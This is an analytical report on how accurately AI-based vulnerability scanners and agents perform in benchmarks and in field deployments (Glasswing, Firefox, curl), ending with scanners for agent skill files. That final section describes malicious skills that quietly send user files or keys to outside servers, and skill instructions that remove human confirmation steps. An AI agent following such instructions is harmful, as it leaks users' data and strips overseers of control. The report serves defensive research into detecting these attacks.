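A tool can also have a low false discovery rate while finding very few flaws. CodeQL raised 6,345 empty-pointer warnings on the multimedia project gpac, and 76% of a sample were false, mostly because the functions involved never return an empty pointer. Codex raised four on the same project, all correct. Few developers would read all of CodeQL's warnings, but if the sample is representative, roughly 1,500 of them were correct, and Codex's list was far from complete.

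Across all the tools and models, Li, Jiang and colleagues collected 5,896 false positives and sorted them by cause. In 3,734 cases (63%), the tool misidentified what a point in the program does. IRIS, for example, labelled `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in a table, as a dangerous operation. Another 861 (15%) came from failing to follow the program across functions or files. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because one function returned without releasing memory, although the function's caller releases it. In 543 cases (9%), the tool missed a safeguard, such as a check that makes the input harmless.

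These shares do not describe language models in general, because the four traditional analysers produced 1,888 of the false positives and IRIS with GPT-4 produced another 1,870. CodeQL's most common cause of false positives was losing track across functions, at 36%. Claude Code's 103 false positives were more evenly spread, with 42% from misjudged program points and just under 20% from each of the other two causes.

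Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and Claude Code $9.67, or roughly $4 and $8 per real finding. Both took about a quarter of an hour. Among the specialised tools, RepoAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $173 per project and reached $1,248 on one, while LLMDFA with GPT-4 took an average of 33 hours. CodeQL, which needs no language model, took 21 minutes on average. For the agents, reviewers' time is a bigger burden than the fees. Manual inspection took 25 minutes per warning, and at that rate a reviewer would spend 43 hours on Claude Code's false alarms and less than four on Codex's.

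### Reproducing a flaw from its description

CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, tests whether an agent can trigger known vulnerabilities. Each of its 1,507 tasks gives the agent a C or C++ project and a description of a past vulnerability in it. The agent must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed one.

Agents built on early-2025 models managed this in fewer than 20% of the tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), published in September, lists GPT-5.5 Cyber at 85.6% and Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1%. In November, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reported 85.3% for GLM-5.3.

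Ding and Wu also checked whether a pass shows that a model triggered the intended flaw. They found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%), including 110 where the description and the fix both pointed to a different defect from the one in the reference crash report. Of the 1,286 inputs with which GLM-5.3 had passed, 89 triggered some other defect and 10 had insufficient evidence to judge. Counting only hits on the intended flaw lowers the score to 78.8%. That correction is small compared with a rise of more than 65 percentage points, but it is larger than the gaps between the leading models.

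Scores also depend on how the test is run. In *CyberFactory* (2026), GLM 5.2 solved 43.3% of tasks when allowed one hour for each, and 46.5% when given only 15 minutes but also written instructions on how to analyse vulnerabilities. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor that tests the whole process, found that success rates rose substantially when agents had 60 minutes instead of 30, but rose less from 60 to 90. More than half of the Claude Opus runs stopped early because they hit the spending limit. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both had the same time, money and instructions.

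### Finding the right files

CyberGym's descriptions give the agent a rough idea of where to look. For *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, published in September 2026, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues collected 500 vulnerabilities from 290 projects and told the agent only the general class of weakness, such as path traversal. The agent could read and search the files but could not run any code, and it had to name the files containing the flaw within 15 commands. The correct answers were the program files that the developers changed to fix the flaw.

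The best of 27 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored an F1 of 0.229. On average, 31% of the files it flagged were correct, and it found 22% of the correct files. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model found any correct files. Antares-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters but was trained for this task, scored 0.223. Semgrep scored 0.086 and CodeQL 0.023.

The models did much worse on large projects, with an average F1 of 0.598 for projects under 100 kilobytes and 0.058 for those over 10 megabytes. The limit of fifteen commands partly explains the low scores, because fifteen commands can cover little of a large project. About a third of all failures were runs that used nearly all their commands without giving an answer. Li, Jiang and colleagues set no such limit on Codex and Claude Code, which averaged dozens of tool calls per warning.

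Priyanshu and colleagues then gave each model the repaired version of the same project, where the right response was to report nothing. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting still named files in 72% of cases, and Antares-3B in 97%. GPT-5 Nano named files in only 13%, but it had also found almost nothing in the vulnerable versions. A report on a repaired project may be correct, since the project may contain another unrecorded flaw of the same class. Even so, models that search hard for a flaw seem likely to report one whether or not it exists.

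### What trained classifiers learn instead of the flaw

A classifier that scores one function at a time costs much less to run than an agent, but it can do well on tests without recognising the flaw. In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) documented three ways this happens. They measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their test set had 7,270 functions, of which 322 were vulnerable.

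One shortcut a model can learn is to judge code by its project's style. After removing overlaps with the test data, Zhao and colleagues had only 197 vulnerable functions to train on, alongside 5,026 harmless ones. They added 3,357 vulnerable functions from other archives, but no harmless ones. The trained model scored just 0.602 on the test set. It also flagged 94% of 1,924 harmless functions from the same sources as the added code, apparently because it had learned to recognise those projects by features such as formatting and naming.

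Length is another shortcut, since long functions are more often vulnerable. Ranking the test functions by length alone, without reading the code, scored 0.688. Adding the name of each function's source dataset raised the score to 0.734, close to the 0.743 scored by Jev 1.13, a commercial model built for quick yes-or-no decisions.

The most revealing test compares a vulnerable function with its repaired version. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained only on the clean data scored well overall (0.804), but it gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 33% of 271 pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Repairs usually add checks, and the model may have learned to associate them with risky code. Length alone doesn't explain the result, which also held in the 51 pairs where the repair didn't make the function longer.

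Cyber-JEV tries to correct this by training on groups that contain a vulnerable function, its repaired version and unchanged functions from the same file. The model has to rank the vulnerable function highest, and it can't rely on the project's style, which every function in the group shares. The overall score rose slightly, to 0.814. On the 271 pairs, the share ranked correctly rose to 48%, still no better than chance. On two other sets of real fixes, with 309 and 72 pairs, the share reached 52% and 63%. Training only on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions raised the shares to between 56% and 81%.

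Such a model can still help reviewers decide which code to read first, though they have to find the flaws themselves. When Zhao and colleagues allowed Cyber-JEV the same number of alerts as Jev, 4,031, it missed 16 vulnerable functions, compared with 39 for Jev. But those alerts covered more than half of the functions in the test, and fewer than 8% of the alerts were correct.

### Filtering another tool's warnings

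A language model can read a traditional analyser's warnings and discard those it judges false, instead of searching for flaws itself. The share of false alarms removed and the share of real flaws lost with them both matter, but summaries tend to lead with the first.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested three agent frameworks on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain planted flaws. Together, four traditional tools flagged 98.3% of the programs without flaws. The best combination, the framework SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4 (a 2025 model), cut this to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it examined, or 22%.

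*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 433 warnings from an in-house code analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Staff said one warning takes 10 to 20 minutes to check. The best method, LLM4PFA, extracts the conditions that must hold along the code path in the warning and has a language model check whether they can all be true at once. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, but also wrongly dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs.

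| Warnings and filter | False alarms removed | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | about 94% | 22% |
| Java projects, OpenHands with GPT-5 | 93% | 67% (12 of 18) |
| Recent C/C++ projects, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% (1 of 28) |
| Tencent, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| Tencent, LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |

The headline figure in the second row can mislead. Xiong and Zhang report that the best result for any agent in real Java projects was identifying 93.3% of false alarms. That agent, the OpenHands framework running GPT-5, did so by dismissing most of the warnings, including two-thirds of the correct ones. With DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands dismissed no real flaws but identified only 39% of the false alarms. An organisation has to decide whether it would rather miss real flaws or review more false alarms.

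On the OWASP Benchmark, the share of real flaws that SWE-agent wrongly dismissed varied widely by type. It dismissed about 1% of SQL injections and 2% of command injections, which can be identified by tracing where the data goes. It dismissed 77% of weak cryptography flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws, which can only be identified by knowing what experts consider safe. A team could use such a filter for injection warnings and send cryptography warnings straight to a person.

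Xiong and Zhang also examined why agents did better than a single question to the same model. On 50 warnings from recent C/C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 identified 36% of the false alarms when asked once and 95% when working through SWE-agent. When asked once but given all the files that the agent had opened, it still identified only 36%, so the gain evidently came from working through the evidence step by step. Not every model showed this gain. With DeepSeek Chat, SWE-agent turned 145 correct dismissals into false alarms, often because it moved on from the warning to other possible problems in the same file.

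At Tencent, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would leave about 112 of the 433 warnings for people to read, saving 50 to 110 hours of checking for about $50. It would also discard warnings about 13 real bugs. Du and colleagues suggest that the method could replace at least one round of manual review without making the process less reliable, based on a version with DeepSeek-R1 that lost 14% of the real bugs. That holds only if a person still checks the discarded warnings or if the existing reviewers miss as many bugs, and the study did not measure how many they miss.

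Results may not carry over from one company to another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four newly labelled sets of warnings that no model could have seen, and the best model's F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 depending on the set. Having models debate each other, or taking the most consistent of several answers, did not help in most cases. Older trained classifiers transfer even worse. One of them, LineVul, classified all of Tencent's warnings as false alarms, which gave it an accuracy of 76% and a recall of zero.

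### Copilot's code review in early 2025

In a much-cited study, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested GitHub Copilot's code review, a feature that comments on proposed changes to a program. They ran the February 2025 public preview on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code with hundreds of documented flaws. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, most of them about spelling or style, and identified no critical vulnerabilities. It reviewed 878 files from a flawed version of the network tool Wireshark and made no comments.

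The test was harder than normal use because Amro and Alalfi submitted whole programs as single changes, in one case with more than 1,000 files. A developer would normally submit only a few files at a time. Repeating a review could also change the result. For one web application, Copilot made no comments the first time and seven the second, some about security. When Amro and Alalfi asked Copilot's chat feature about a configuration file that the code review had skipped, it found the vulnerabilities there.

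The 2025 study tested a preview of Copilot's reviewer that is now nearly two years old. By October 2026, according to the documentation that Zhao and colleagues consulted, the reviewer gathered context from the rest of the project and suggested fixes, and GitHub still advised adding a human review. The documentation doesn't measure how many flaws the current product catches, and the 2025 study is a poor guide because the product may now catch more or fewer. The recall of Codex and Claude Code a year later shows that the failure was not inherent in using language models for this task.

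### Leaked answers and untested flaws

Most of the flaws in these tests had been public for years, along with their fixes, so the models' training data may have included the answers. Researchers have looked for evidence of this and found little. Li, Jiang and colleagues found no explicit reliance on vulnerability records in the agents' logs. When Xiong and Zhang gave three models only the file names from the OWASP Benchmark and asked which programs were vulnerable, the models did no better than chance. *CyberGym-E2E* reports no significant effect of memorisation.

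These checks would catch a model that repeats a memorised answer, but they may miss one that flags code because the fix was in its training data. Flaws newer than the training data are a better test. In Xiong and Zhang's study, the filter did very well on recent C/C++ warnings from projects with fixes dated 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended. However, there were only 50 of these warnings, and some concerned issues such as unused variables, which are hardly security flaws. The localisation benchmark offers indirect evidence that prior exposure to a flaw is not enough for a model to find it. All but 21 of its 500 vulnerabilities were public before 2026, yet the models failed to locate most of them.

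The narrow range of flaws is probably a bigger limitation than leakage. The eight types that Li, Jiang and colleagues used all involve mishandled memory or resources, or untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation. They left out other types, including flaws that depend on the timing of two operations. CyberGym includes only flaws that crash a program. Neither test includes a missing permission check like the one in `show_user`, so a high score on either is not evidence that a scanner would notice one.

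## What code scanners have found in deployed software

In 2026, scanners built on language models found thousands of previously unknown bugs in widely used software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a running record of its own scans. By November, outside security firms had judged 94% of the findings they reviewed from those scans to be real. In contrast, when Li, Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Code on live projects with an earlier Claude model, most of its warnings were wrong. The two results conflict less than they seem to because the firms reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, gave priority to those that looked most serious, and counted a bug as real even if nobody was likely to fix it.

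### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not offer to the public. It also scans open-source projects itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
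| Candidates | 37,966 | – |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31% of those judged real |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | – |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | – |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

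A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced. One of six security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source project. However, Anthropic sent 63% of the reports directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because they had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these reports may include false positives. The 5,087 "disclosed" vulnerabilities have therefore not all been confirmed.

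The 94.2%, which the dashboard calls a "true positive rate", is precision among the reviewed findings, not recall, so it doesn't measure how many flaws Claude missed.

The figure also depends on a generous definition, which includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and ones that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach or the project does not try to prevent that kind of attack. Anthropic explains that it relies on the firms' verdicts, which come before the maintainers see the report. It considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

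*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed and 97 patched as of 22 May. By November, the number patched had risen more than sixfold, and the number reported but not known to be patched had tripled to about 4,460.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total number of findings reported, the number acknowledged and the number reported without outside review all fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of other Claude findings. The number reported after outside review was not among them, which suggests that the reviewing firms had caught most duplicates before they reached a maintainer.

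Anthropic's ledger includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the details. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by the security company VulnCheck, counts about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawals among the ledger's 7,349 entries. VulnCheck asks how the true positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. Part of the answer is that the rate covers only findings the firms reviewed, and duplicates count as correct. VulnCheck also attributes the duplicates to other people finding the same bugs first, but Anthropic's glossary uses the term only for repeats among its own findings.

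VulnCheck's other objection is that the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, against 629 on the dashboard. Delay may explain some of the gap, because the ledger omits a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after a patch. VulnCheck also searched public records and attributed 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. That is about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders finding the flaws first could also explain the low rate of exploitation, and most of the reported flaws are still secret.

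### How well the severity ratings held up

A scanner may find a real bug but greatly overrate its severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. For a team that cares only about serious flaws, the second figure is the scanner's precision.

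Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a smaller comparison by Echo, a company that sells software security products. Of 27 published vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. It rated eight as critical, and only one of those ratings held up. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running automated workflows, as critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A scanner that reads only the source code may be unable to determine who holds such credentials.

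### What companies found in their own code

Companies that scan their own software can fix what they find without waiting for a volunteer. Among Anthropic's partners that do this, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has described its experience in the most detail. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that the April 2026 release of Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

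A very small web page could trigger one of the bugs by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table with an unusual layout setting, which overflowed a 16-bit field in the browser's memory. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, had missed this bug for years. Another bug, in the code for a common form element, was 15 years old.

Mozilla had previously used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read risky code without running it, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The new system gives each agent a target file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test case that demonstrates the bug. Telling an agent that a bug exists would normally lead to false findings, as it did with the repaired projects in the localisation benchmark. But Mozilla's agents have to produce a working test, so the system can discard suspicions that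 they fail to reproduce. It also removes duplicates before engineers see the results.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025. Its breakdown implies that its AI system found roughly 345 of the 423, while outsiders reported 41 and older techniques such as fuzzing found the rest. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla reports the number of fixed bugs but not the number of candidates its system rejected, so the system's precision cannot be calculated. Mozilla rates many bugs as high severity based on the type of crash alone, without building an attack, and a single such bug is usually not enough to take over the browser.

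Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives no number for either. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Some of the other findings may have been real but repeated or too minor to report.

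OpenAI's competing product, Codex Security, also scans projects, tests the flaws it finds and suggests fixes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI published the code of the product's command-line tool in July 2026 but kept the scanner for approved customers. Most outsiders therefore cannot test how often the scanner is right, though they can inspect the tool that sends code to it.

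### Better models or more searching

The jump in discoveries does not by itself show that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by the AI research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks that use flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

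Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in model credits, so these organisations may simply have searched much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The Firefox results don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, but Mozilla was building and expanding its system during those months, and credits both the models and its improved techniques. Separating the two effects would require running both models on the same version of the code with the same system and budget.

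Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws more accurately by severity, which would save reviewers a lot of time. But the evidence on ranking only compares Mythos Preview with its predecessors, so the model could still often overstate severity.

### The burden on maintainers

Open-source maintainers first knew AI bug reports mainly as a nuisance. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the reports they got from language models used to be "mostly slop". It links to *Death by a thousand slops*, a July 2025 post by Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data transfer tool curl. Mozilla attributes the problem to the fact that anyone can ask a model for a flaw with almost no effort, while a maintainer must work slowly through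 a plausible report to discover that it is wrong.

AI security reports later improved. In October, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quoted Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library. He called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but considered Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued a working exploit because an engineer can use it to verify the flaw immediately.

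Even correct reports create work for maintainers, and by May 2026 some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High and critical bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches at that point: the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is weaker in November than it was in May.

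Companies patch their own code faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanner for business customers, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later committed $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that support open-source maintainers, to help their projects keep up.

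Reviewing candidate flaws had become a bottleneck for Anthropic too. By October it had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans enrolled projects and sends the findings to their maintainers without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can specify what to test and which inputs an attacker might control, and they can pause the reports. An unreviewed finding has no 90-day deadline for public disclosure, although the deadline may start if Anthropic later validates the finding.

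Before the launch, professional security testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version's scans of 48 projects. According to Pogorelec, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

### Forty-five reports to curl

The experience of curl was very different. Its developers enrolled in late October 2026, and on 5 November they received an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one as medium and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

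| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code in curl with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

Of the 45 reports, 11% identified vulnerabilities and another 80% identified ordinary bugs, so 91% identified real problems. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He added that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% partly reflects a change in the project's standards. Even so, the 80% is far higher than the share of vulnerability reports that turned out to be ordinary bugs earlier in the year, which was 43%.

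The maintainers had to check all 45 findings within days, alongside reports from other people. Stenberg turned the findings into public issues over several days to ease his team's workload. He found the reports far too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes required human analysis. On 18 November, 11 bugs were still not fixed. No user had complained about any of these problems, and many were unlikely to cause trouble in practice. Stenberg said curl would reconsider taking part if future findings were equally trivial.

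The scan also provides some rare evidence about recall. Mythos Preview had examined curl in the spring and found one low-severity vulnerability, along with four false positives. Epoch AI suggested that earlier AI tools had already found everything the model could have found. The autumn scan then found five more vulnerabilities. Some may have been in new code, and Anthropic does not say which model OSS Scanner used, but the nearly clean result in the spring evidently did not mean that later scans would find nothing.

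### Reconciling field results with controlled tests

The table below gives precision by the standard each group of judges applied. The last two rows combine C/C++ and Java projects from the test by Li, Jiang and colleagues.

| Findings | What counted as correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 6,376 reviewed Claude findings, to November 2026 | Any real bug, even a duplicate or one nobody will fix | 94% |
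| 1,752 rated high or critical by Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Real, and high or critical | 62% |
| 45 OSS Scanner reports to curl, November 2026 | Real bug | 91% |
| The same 45 reports | Vulnerability, in the maintainers' view | 11% |
| 131 Claude Code warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Real flaw of the type reported | 21% |
| 44 Codex warnings, GPT-5.4 | Real flaw of the type reported | 80% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the middle column. Many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs would probably count as true positives on Anthropic's dashboard, which includes real faults that a project doesn't try to defend against. Li, Jiang and colleagues were stricter, and labelled a warning false if, for example, the rest of the program made the fault impossible. A security firm that triggers the same fault by calling the function directly might accept it as a real bug in hard-to-reach code.

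Which findings were reviewed probably matters as much. By May, the outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings. Most of these must have been ones that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, although only 27% of all candidates had those ratings. Echo also warned that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. The 97 findings in the OSS Scanner trial were all high or critical too, while curl's were nearly all low.

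Of the 37,966 November candidates, 31,590 had no outside review. If half of those are real, the precision for the full set is 57%. If only 11% are real, as in curl's strict count, it is 25%. The 50% and 11% are assumptions, not estimates, and curl is an unusually well-checked project, but the 94.2% precision among reviewed candidates is compatible with both.

Running the code also explains part of the difference. Mozilla credits this step with making its scans practical, and the outside firms reproduce each problem before accepting it. Li, Jiang and colleagues instead scored the warnings as the agents issued them. But a successful test proves only that the fault exists. The reports to curl included files for reproducing the problems, which may help explain why 91% were real bugs, but most of those bugs were of no use to an attacker.

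Some types of flaw are easier to confirm than others. About two-thirds of the CVE entries published on Anthropic's dashboard involve reading or writing outside a reserved area of memory, or using memory after its release, which standard tools detect when the program runs. Confirming several of the Java flaws in the controlled test, such as path traversal, may require a working server and a realistic attack. The dashboard also lists some flaws that cause no crash, including a complete bypass of the login system in the messaging platform Rocket.Chat and a missing permission check in Gitea, a code-hosting service. Scanners can therefore find the kind of flaw that the controlled tests left out, but the share they find is unknown.

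Newer models surely account for some, but not all, of the improvement. The field results come largely from Mythos Preview and its successors. However, Codex reached 80% in the controlled test with a publicly available model, and curl accepted only 11% of the vulnerabilities reported by a service that uses what Anthropic calls its strongest models.

No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Anthropic could remove the largest uncertainty in its record by sending the firms a random sample of the unreviewed candidates. A sample of about 400 would let it estimate the share that are real bugs to within five percentage points. If the maintainers then judged the same 400, Anthropic would also learn how many of the real bugs were vulnerabilities.

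## Scanning the instruction files that AI agents load

An agent skill consists of a file of written instructions, `SKILL.md`, and often scripts and reference documents. When a task matches the skill's description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them, using whatever access the user has given it to files, the network and the command line. Anyone can publish a skill. The directory skills.sh listed more than 1.3 million on 18 October 2026, according to *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In tests, the better scanners catch most known malicious skills, but many also flag a large share of harmless ones. They also tend to miss instructions that are risky without being malicious, mainly because their developers built them to look for attacks.

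### Harm that appears only in combination

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill for making PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script on the finished file after every edit, which looks like a sensible precaution. The script sends whatever file it receives to a web server, as many legitimate tools do. Together, the instruction and the script send a copy of the user's presentation to a stranger each time. To catch this, a scanner has to connect the instruction that supplies the private file with the script that sends it away.

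*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 76.3% of cases of leaked passwords and keys required reading the description and the code together.

Zhao and colleagues' scanner, SCS, uses a language model to translate each instruction into simple code, such as "read this file" or "send this data". It then traces data through the translated instructions and the real scripts as if they were one program. Depending on the model, SCS translated 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 sampled steps correctly. It flagged the PowerPoint skill with every model tested, while two scanners that relied only on fixed rules classified it as harmless.

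Two skills can also be harmless separately but dangerous together. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, give the example of a backup skill that copies the user's keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill, by another author, that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Most scanners examine one skill at a time and would miss the connection. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that maps how skills pass data to each other. On 1,325 sets of skills, about half of them risky, it had 98.7% precision and 99.6% recall. A language model given the same sets without the map had 98.4% recall but only 64.5% precision.

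### Instructions that loosen human oversight

Some instructions change how much control a person has over the agent. "Push without confirmation" loosens oversight, while "never push without confirmation" tightens it. Most people who write instructions that loosen oversight only want to save time. But an agent told not to ask for confirmation will not ask even when it has misread the task or is following instructions from a malicious web page.

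In October 2026, Sanko and Tian examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub projects for *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*. They used keyword patterns to pick out 1.37 million passages that might concern oversight, mostly single sentences, bullet points or lines of code. They labelled 2,097 of these by hand, and a language model also labelled 1,000 of them. They estimate that 36.4% of the distinct passages tighten oversight and 13.3% loosen it. About 70% of the loosening instructions apply unconditionally, rather than only in settings such as automated tests. A classifier trained on the labels found at least one loosening instruction in 5.8% of the skills, or about 88,000. That is probably an undercount, because the keyword patterns catch only an estimated 32% of loosening instructions, with a wide margin of error.

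Sanko and Tian then tested two open-source scanners, Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on 400 of the labelled passages, 61 of which loosened oversight. They ran each scanner with its fixed rules alone and with GPT-5.4 added. They also asked GPT-5.4 to classify the same passages using their codebook, the written definitions behind their labels.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of flags on passages that tighten oversight |
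|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 14% | 2% | 0.03 | 29% |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 39% | 15% | 0.21 | 13% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 21% | 21% | 0.21 | 29% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 27% | 46% | 0.34 | 23% |
| Flagged by either scanner with GPT-5.4 | 28% | 51% | 0.36 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with the codebook | 71% | 61% | 0.65 | 4% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The figures imply that the two scanners together raised about 111 flags, and 31 of those were correct. GPT-5.4 with the codebook raised about 52 flags, and 37 of those were correct.

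The scanners' rules and prompts target attacks, and an instruction to skip a confirmation is not an attack. The codebook's criteria are instead whether a passage concerns human control over the agent, whether it tells the agent to do something or merely describes it, and whether it leaves the person with more or less control. The last criterion separates risks from guardrails. SkillSpector's rule against excessive independence lacks this criterion, so it flags "do not auto-approve" as well as instructions to approve automatically.

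The choice of model mattered less. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.56 with the codebook, still well above either scanner running the full GPT-5.4.

However, the two setups differed in more than wording. With the codebook, GPT-5.4 judged one preselected passage at a time, whereas the scanners had to search whole files. The reference labels also came from the codebook, so GPT-5.4 had the exact criteria for a right answer. The gain in precision is clear, but with only 61 loosening passages, the difference in recall could be due to chance.

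Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, provide cleaner evidence that prompt wording affects detection. They revised only the prompts of skill-vetter, a skill that tells a coding agent how to inspect other skills. Its F1 for detecting malicious skills rose in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

### How well scanners catch malicious skills

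Zhao and colleagues tested scanners on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, and Yang and colleagues used 886 malicious and 591 benign ones. All results below are for GPT-5.4. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, uses an agent to inspect the files and review its own findings.

| Scanner | Test | Precision | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Zhao and colleagues | 63.2% | 98.3% | 57% |
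| Cisco | Yang and colleagues | 88.9% | 88.1% | 17% |
| SkillSpector | Zhao and colleagues | 62.0% | 99.1% | 61% |
| SkillSpector | Yang and colleagues | 86.4% | 94.2% | 22% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Zhao and colleagues | 79.7% | 94.0% | 24% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yang and colleagues | 93.8% | 86.1% | 8% |
| SCS | Zhao and colleagues | 76.7% | 95.7% | 29% |
| skill-vetter | Yang and colleagues | 82.2% | 94.6% | 31% |

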